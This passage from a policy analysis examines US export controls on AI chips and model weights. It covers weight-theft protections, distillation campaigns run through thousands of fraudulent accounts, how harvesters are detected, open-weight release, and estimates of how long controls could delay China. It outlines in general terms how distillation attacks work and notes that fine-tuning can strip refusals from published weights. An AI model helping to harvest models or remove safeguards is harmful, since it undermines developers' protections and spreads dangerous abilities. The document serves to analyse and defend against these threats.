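Protection therefore has to work before anyone copies the file. A developer can encrypt stored weights, limit the number of staff who can reach them, and use the security features of recent chips to keep them encrypted while the model runs. It can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines, because text for users takes up little bandwidth. The 128-chip pod in the earlier example sends only 0.4 megabytes of text a second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at twice that rate, a thief would need more than 14 days to extract a terabyte over that connection, compared with a few hours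 over an uncapped one-gigabit link.

The cap doesn't stop theft by an employee who can reach the storage system, or theft while the company is moving weights between its own data centres. Sharing weights with trusted outsiders is also a risk. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

AI can help detect theft of model weights by learning normal patterns of staff access and network traffic and flagging unusual copying. Thefts are rare, so most flags will be false, as with shipments. But the developer has all the records and can freeze a transfer within seconds, which BIS can't do with a server on its way from Taiwan to Malaysia.

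### Distillation through a public service

Ninth Harbour can avoid breaking into anything by opening an account with an AI company. Distillation then works roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a large number of prompts in the area they want to improve, such as debugging software.
2. They send the prompts to the stronger model and save the answers.
3. They train their own model to produce similar answers.

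The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and engineers can use the grades as rewards in further training. Distillation is a normal technique that developers use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes contentious when a competitor does it without permission.

The American developer Anthropic made the most detailed distillation accusations of 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) names three Chinese developers and accuses them of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a June letter to US senators and White House officials. That accusation covers almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of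 song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

| Accused developer | Exchanges Anthropic reports | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step and long tasks |

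Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment. Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the other three companies, so the public account is one-sided.

Some of the evidence sounds strong. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But the post doesn't include the underlying data, so outsiders can't check these claims. Anthropic also competes with these companies and was asking Congress to act against them.

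It is clearer that the harvesting happened than how much the Chinese models gained from it. Anthropic claims that the models' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it offers no measurement. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models further. The accused companies could measure the gain directly by training the same model with and without the harvested answers, but they have little reason to publish the results.

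Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. This is partly true. Ninth Harbour needs chips to build a model good enough to learn from the answers, and to train it on them. But Anthropic's own servers produce the answers. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens and the service charged $20 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost $576,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model. Distillation probably reduces the number of chips a follower needs, though not to zero.

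### Finding the harvesters

A developer can't catch harvesters just by looking for heavy users. In the Alibaba case, the 28.8 million exchanges came from 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or fewer than 26 a day, which is modest for a programmer who works with an AI assistant.

A developer therefore has to recognise that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts belong together, much as investigators link shell companies. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks innocent on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. It has built AI classifiers to detect such coordination, as well as prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, which is valuable training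 material.

Flagging accounts for repetition alone would also catch many lawful customers. A company that uses Claude to sort insurance claims, for example, may send the same instructions a million times. The harvesters make detection harder by buying access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the harvesting with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

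The results so far are mixed. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the alleged Alibaba campaign started two months after Anthropic described its defences, and was larger than the three earlier ones combined. At that stage, detection was evidently more useful for attributing campaigns than for preventing them.

Stricter identity checks would raise the harvesters' costs, and Anthropic has tightened them for the education, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most. A developer can also make the answers less useful for training, for instance by hiding the model's detailed reasoning, although honest customers may want to see it. Sharing information between companies should help too, since a reseller that loses its accounts at one can move to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed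 to share information about distillation attempts. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic still wants Congress to make this easier because it believes antitrust rules hinder it.

### What law reaches a model's answers

Harvesting Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and the company doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But a contract is hard to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou that bought access from a reseller under a false name. Anthropic's legal position is also a little awkward, because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and it argues that this was fair use.

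Export law hasn't normally covered a model's answers either, because BIS advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and that advice also applied to using software remotely. In June 2026 senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies caught using American models' output to train competitors, according to Eastland. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Sydney Kamlager-Dove backed a related House bill. Such a sanction could cost Alibaba, which does business around the world, far more than it would cost a start-up with few foreign customers.

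On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further with a single company, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign nationals in the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and called the order disproportionate.

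Anthropic could not reliably distinguish foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June and had lifted the restrictions on both models by 30 June.

The order left unclear what the exported item was. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether it was the weights, the act of running the model, or the ability itself. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that American developers' weights stay in the United States while cloud services make the models' abilities available worldwide. A control on moving weights would not cover that cloud access, but a control on access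 affects every customer.

The legal basis is also doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so every developer would know when it needed a licence.

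Published thresholds would make the rule fairer but not easier to apply to harvesters. To refuse foreigners, a developer has to know who its users are, and the accounts in the Alibaba case allegedly got past Anthropic's checks. An access rule would therefore block honest foreign users, such as a Canadian programmer, more reliably than it would block Ninth Harbour.

### Open release

Ninth Harbour's easiest option is to download an open-weight model. The common lists generally exempt public information, and even the abandoned American control did not cover published weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so Ninth Harbour can often get one without anything leaving the United States.

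A developer has no technical way to take a model back after publishing it. Before release, it can test the model, perhaps with AI programs that search for dangerous behaviour, and can leave risky material out of the training data. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. The developer can't monitor accounts for misuse, because users run the model on their own machines. Anthropic warns that a harvested model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that publishing it would spread its abilities beyond any government's control. If so, one successful harvest could make those abilities available to everyone.

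Restricting open release would also have drawbacks. Universities and small companies depend on open models. Outsiders can also examine these models, which is how Will DePue found traces of restricted chips in Chinese weights. An American ban would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, so users might switch to Chinese models.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has been about four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, estimates that two Chinese open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The lag is

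lag = date an open model reaches a given level − date a closed model first reached it

These estimates depend on the tests, and a developer can tune a model to do well on public ones, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. If closed developers have stronger models that they haven't released, the real gap is larger. Some of the catching up may also come from distillation. If so, better defences against it would widen the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

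A short lag between closed and open models reduces the value of keeping weights secret. If Ninth Harbour stole a newly released closed model, it would gain roughly four months over waiting for an open one of similar ability. Even a perfectly enforced control on closed weights could not keep an ability from spreading for much longer than that lag, unless open developers slowed down too.

### Running a published model still takes chips

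Chip controls can't stop Ninth Harbour from getting published weights, but they can limit what the firm does with them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 chips. In practice, Ninth Harbour would use two eight-chip servers, which leaves some memory for running the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these 16 chips produce 2,000 tokens a second in total. A small team of hackers could use them to run 40 copies of an AI agent, each writing 50 tokens a second. A chatbot with 10 million daily users who each receive 5,000 tokens would need about 290 sets of 16 chips, or more than 4,600 H100s, even if demand were spread evenly through the day.

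Chip controls therefore hinder a national chatbot service far more than a team looking for weaknesses in other people's computers. Smugglers can easily supply two servers, and renting them is still legal in many cases. The November rule's limit allows 757 H100s, enough for 47 groups of 16, or about 1,900 agents working around the clock.

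## Slowing versus stopping: what delay the restrictions could buy

In this section, AI is the restricted item. Ninth Harbour, the invented Shenzhen firm, can get 16 chips to run a published model whatever the US government does. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so the restrictions are more likely to delay the firm there. How long they delay it depends on what else it can buy or rent, and what it can do without.

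### Denial, delay and raised cost

Denial means that a country never gets a restricted item, or at least not while the control lasts. Delay means that it gets the item later. Raised cost means that it gets the item on time but has to spend more money or staff on it, or accept lower quality. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the United States has never settled whether its policy aims to cap Chinese capability, slow it or only shape how it develops.

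At any one time, a capability that restrictions have denied looks the same as one they have only delayed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American government AI institutes. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, the model never gained full control of the target, while leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese developers lacked this capability in July 2026, but if one of them has it by next summer, the gap was a delay.

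Showing that a control caused delay requires comparing the date when a country reached some level of AI capability with the date when the country would have reached it without the control, and nobody can observe the second date. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones doesn't prove that controls caused a delay, because Chinese developers might have trailed anyway.

Higher cost is the easiest effect to show, because sellers quote prices. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites one person who said sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips. That was about three times the price a year earlier. Part of the rise has other causes, since a worldwide memory shortage also made Chinese AI chips 20 to 50% more expensive within two months this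 year, according to CNews, a Russian news site that also relayed Reuters. A fair test would compare prices in China with prices elsewhere on the same day.

Higher prices delay only buyers who can't pay them. At triple the price, a start-up with a fixed budget of $90 million would get 100 of those servers instead of 300. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than $35 billion worth of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, so they could probably pay triple and lose little time if servers were available.

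### A delay of about five months

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. Suppose that enforcement had stopped every one of them and that nothing had replaced them. China would have two thirds of its compute. If that compute grows 2.5 times a year, which is an assumption, it returns to the old level after T years, where

2/3 × 2.5^T = 1, so T = ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.44 years

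or about five months (ln is the natural logarithm). The general formula is

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ share of compute left) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

This delay stays the same over time. If smugglers would have supplied a third of the compute every year, then ten years of perfect enforcement would still leave the country five months behind where it would have been. The delay lengthens only if controls slow the growth of compute. If compute grows 2.2 times a year instead of 2.5, a year of growth at the slower rate equals 0.86 years at the faster one, so the country falls another 1.7 months behind every year.

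| Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| Enforcement stops all smuggling, compute grows 2.5 times a year | 5.3 months |
| Same, but compute doubles each year | 7.0 months |
| Same, but compute grows fourfold each year | 3.5 months |
| Smuggling was at the low end of Epoch's range | 2.6 months |
| Smuggling was at the high end of Epoch's range | 10.4 months |
| Other sources replace half of the missing chips | 2.4 months |
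| Algorithms also become three times as efficient each year | 2.4 months |

The rows for Epoch's range keep China's lawful compute fixed and change only the smuggled part. The last row uses an invented rate of algorithmic progress, in which developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. Useful compute then grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year and makes up the lost third much sooner. This assumes that a country short of chips improves its algorithms as fast as everyone else. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also take chips, so the true figure probably lies between the first row and the last.

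### Chinese chips and the memory they lack

Huawei leads Beijing's effort to replace Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's compute output this year and to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware rates one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. But its main comparison, that the chip is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, relies on 4-bit arithmetic that the H20 doesn't support, so nobody can verify it.

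The scarcest part limits how many AI chips China can make. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, although CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, has reportedly started trial production of a recent type of HBM.

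Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese firms have since bought some through the grey market at higher prices, according to CNews. This may be the control with the clearest effect, because it covers a component that few companies make and China can't yet replace. It too will probably only delay China, until CXMT or a rival can make a replacement.

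Some Chinese companies design their own chips and have them made abroad. After the November rule restricted this, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. At half the performance of an H100 each, they would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly an eighth of what Epoch estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. A 950DT costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), so matching one H100 costs about $75,000. That is less than the $112,500 per chip for a grey-market H200 server, though the server price also covers other parts.

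DeepSeek wants these chips for running its models, but Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. Huawei is trying to change that. It has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, and plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one system. Linking many weak chips works but uses more electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's existing 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment.

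### The H200s in Hong Kong

China can also buy some American chips legally. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China with a 25% fee, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. To collect the fee, the government routes the chips from Taiwan through a testing laboratory in the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, as Tang and Tran explain. They cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing rule would allow just under a million H200s into China, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make this year.

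In the six months to May 2026, the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to House committee records cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). But Reuters' sources said in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An earlier report in The Information suggested that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and that it wanted companies to use Chinese chips for running models. Tang and Tran also mention a reported "70:30" ratio, under which companies had to buy a minimum of Chinese chips to get foreign ones.

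Whether a crackdown on smuggling delays China at all may depend on whether Beijing lets in the Hong Kong stock. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory bandwidth, so that stock equals about 600,000 H100s, nearly as many as Epoch's middle estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. If enforcement had stopped every smuggled chip and Beijing had then let in the stock, the five-month delay would have shrunk to about two weeks, based on China's compute at the end of 2025.

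The United States has blocked other purchases. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without action. The January rule had kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank.

### Rented compute

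ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms get about a fifth of their compute by renting abroad. Among clusters large enough to train leading models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, before changing its estimation model, ChinaTalk put the overall share at more than a third. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

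Cutting off a fifth of a country's compute delays it by 2.9 months, by the formula above. Delays from separate cuts add up, because each cut removes a fraction of the compute that the others left. If China lost both the smuggled third and a rented fifth, it would keep 2/3 × 4/5 = 53% of its compute and be delayed by 8.2 months.

But these sources of computing power can also replace each other. Limits on renting can revive smuggling, and Tang and Tran add that easier access to H200s could reduce demand for rented chips. Large, long rental contracts make a quick switch harder. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Political pressure may still end some of these deals. ChinaTalk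 reports that in early November Oracle called off a plan to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after US officials raised concerns.

### Two estimates that include the substitutes

ChinaTalk modelled how long the November rule will delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

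That is more than the simple formula gives. If China lost the third of its large clusters that it rents, the formula would give a delay of 5.3 months, while ChinaTalk's rate implies more than ten. The formula gives ten if compute grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year. ChinaTalk may also expect the rented share to rise by 2028, in which case a ban would remove more.

ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about how much the rule will reduce renting. The amount depends heavily on the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, a lot of that capacity could stay available.

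Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares two policies up to 2030. Under the looser one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers and continue to buy chips. Under the stricter one, it enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The first two rows below are Rhodium's figures for the ratio of American compute to Chinese firms' compute. The other two apply the delay formula, assuming that American compute is the same under both policies and that Chinese compute grows 2.5 times a year.

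| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead under looser policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| US lead under stricter policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Chinese compute, stricter as a share of looser | 58% | 29% | 60% |
| Delay from choosing the stricter policy | 7 months | 16 months | 7 months |

By 2030, the length of the delay depends more on how much Chinese factories can produce than on how well American inspectors enforce the restrictions. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the US government fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

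### How far behind Chinese models are

NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK AI Security Institute now estimates the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged the model to be at least four months behind and probably six. He also noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's general capability index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

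The joint government tests show a wide gap in ability. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

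When models improve faster, the same gap in ability represents a shorter lag in months, or as thezvi puts it, "the months are denser now". The shorter lag is therefore weak evidence that controls have failed. It could mean that rented chips and distillation made up for the missing hardware, or simply that American progress sped up.

The first reports of actual delays came in late November. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, Voice of America) relays a Reuters report that GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had missed its expected November release. An anonymous source predicted that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Another, familiar with Moonshot's operations, predicted that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule had been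 in force for only a week, and existing operators have until February to get a licence, so it can hardly have caused much of Zhipu's delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks that American efforts to stop distillation will affect some developers sooner.

### The case for limiting the spread

The strongest argument for delay concerns AI that helps build better AI. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think models may soon be able to design their successors without human help. They argue that the United States has a short period in which its lead in compute matters most, and that its developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers do too. Their opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, see self-improvement as another step in normal progress. If self-improvement gives the leader a permanent advantage,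 a five-month delay could decide who gets it, but the delay would matter much less if the effects are gradual.

Supporters also say that an agreement would be easier to reach with fewer advanced developers. This depends on the restrictions keeping the group at the frontier small, which has not happened so far. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu all develop large models, and Chinese developers are still within months of the American leaders. The November rule may reduce the number of developers at the frontier. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than others.

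Delay can also give people time to prepare defenses. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. If American developers find that a new model can break into common software, software companies have several months to repair the flaws before anyone can download a model with similar skills. That time is useful only if the companies hear about the flaws. They would probably have most of it even without export controls, since developers who are behind usually need time to catch up.

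Crawford notes that the US government has cited military planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomous weapons as reasons for the controls. Carnegie counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. These attempts show demand, but are little evidence of what the military gained. Many military uses involve running a model on modest hardware, which chip controls hinder least.

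Supporters of the restrictions predicted that China's chips would fall further behind, and on paper this is happening. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

### The case against

Nvidia has long argued that controls cost American companies sales. Tom's Hardware reported this year that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero while Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips. Sales moved to Huawei and other Chinese firms, but part of Nvidia's loss came from Beijing's refusal to admit the H200s, and the $35 billion order for weaker cards suggests that Nvidia still has customers in China. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would threaten "to derail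 innovation and economic growth worldwide", according to TechNewsWorld's *Biden Bashed Over AI Diffusion Policy*. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody can tell whether he was right.

Opponents also predict that controls will make China self-sufficient sooner. CSIS concludes that controls "can delay but not decisively block development", and notes that Beijing used the earlier ones to justify large investments in Chinese chip designers. Huawei's faster schedule fits this prediction. But the H200 decision partly tested the opposite policy, and Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. Tang and Tran conclude that selling H200s does not appear to have changed China's drive to replace American technology. China may have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. Or the 2022 controls may have convinced Beijing not to rely on American supply, and easing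 them later could not change that.

Limits on the spread of chips also affect countries that aren't rivals. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that middle-tier countries would resent being kept a generation behind the frontier and might not accept it. The cap on their imports never took effect, so this prediction is also untested, though Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now face licence requirements for advanced chips. CSIS expects such countries to look for more neutral suppliers, and compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering whether to buy American F-35 fighters. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but its output is under 4% of Nvidia's, so it can't supply many customers abroad soon.

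Supporters want a smaller group of advanced developers because it is easier to coordinate, but a smaller group also concentrates power. Its companies would decide what the most capable AI does and who may use it, and Washington would decide who may join. The November rule already favours American data-centre companies over local ones in the five listed countries. Rhodium's looser policy would go further by routing Chinese demand through American cloud providers. Training leading models is expensive everywhere, and nobody has shown that the controls caused today's concentration, but the controls make it harder for outsiders to catch up.

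Finally, opponents say that controls create distrust, which makes agreements on AI safety less likely. Tang and Tran describe a milder version, in which each new monitoring requirement raises Chinese fears of espionage and gives companies another reason to use Chinese hardware. The US and Chinese governments are still talking, and Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen days after Washington issued the rule on rented compute. But a safety agreement with inspections would require far more of China than a summit does.
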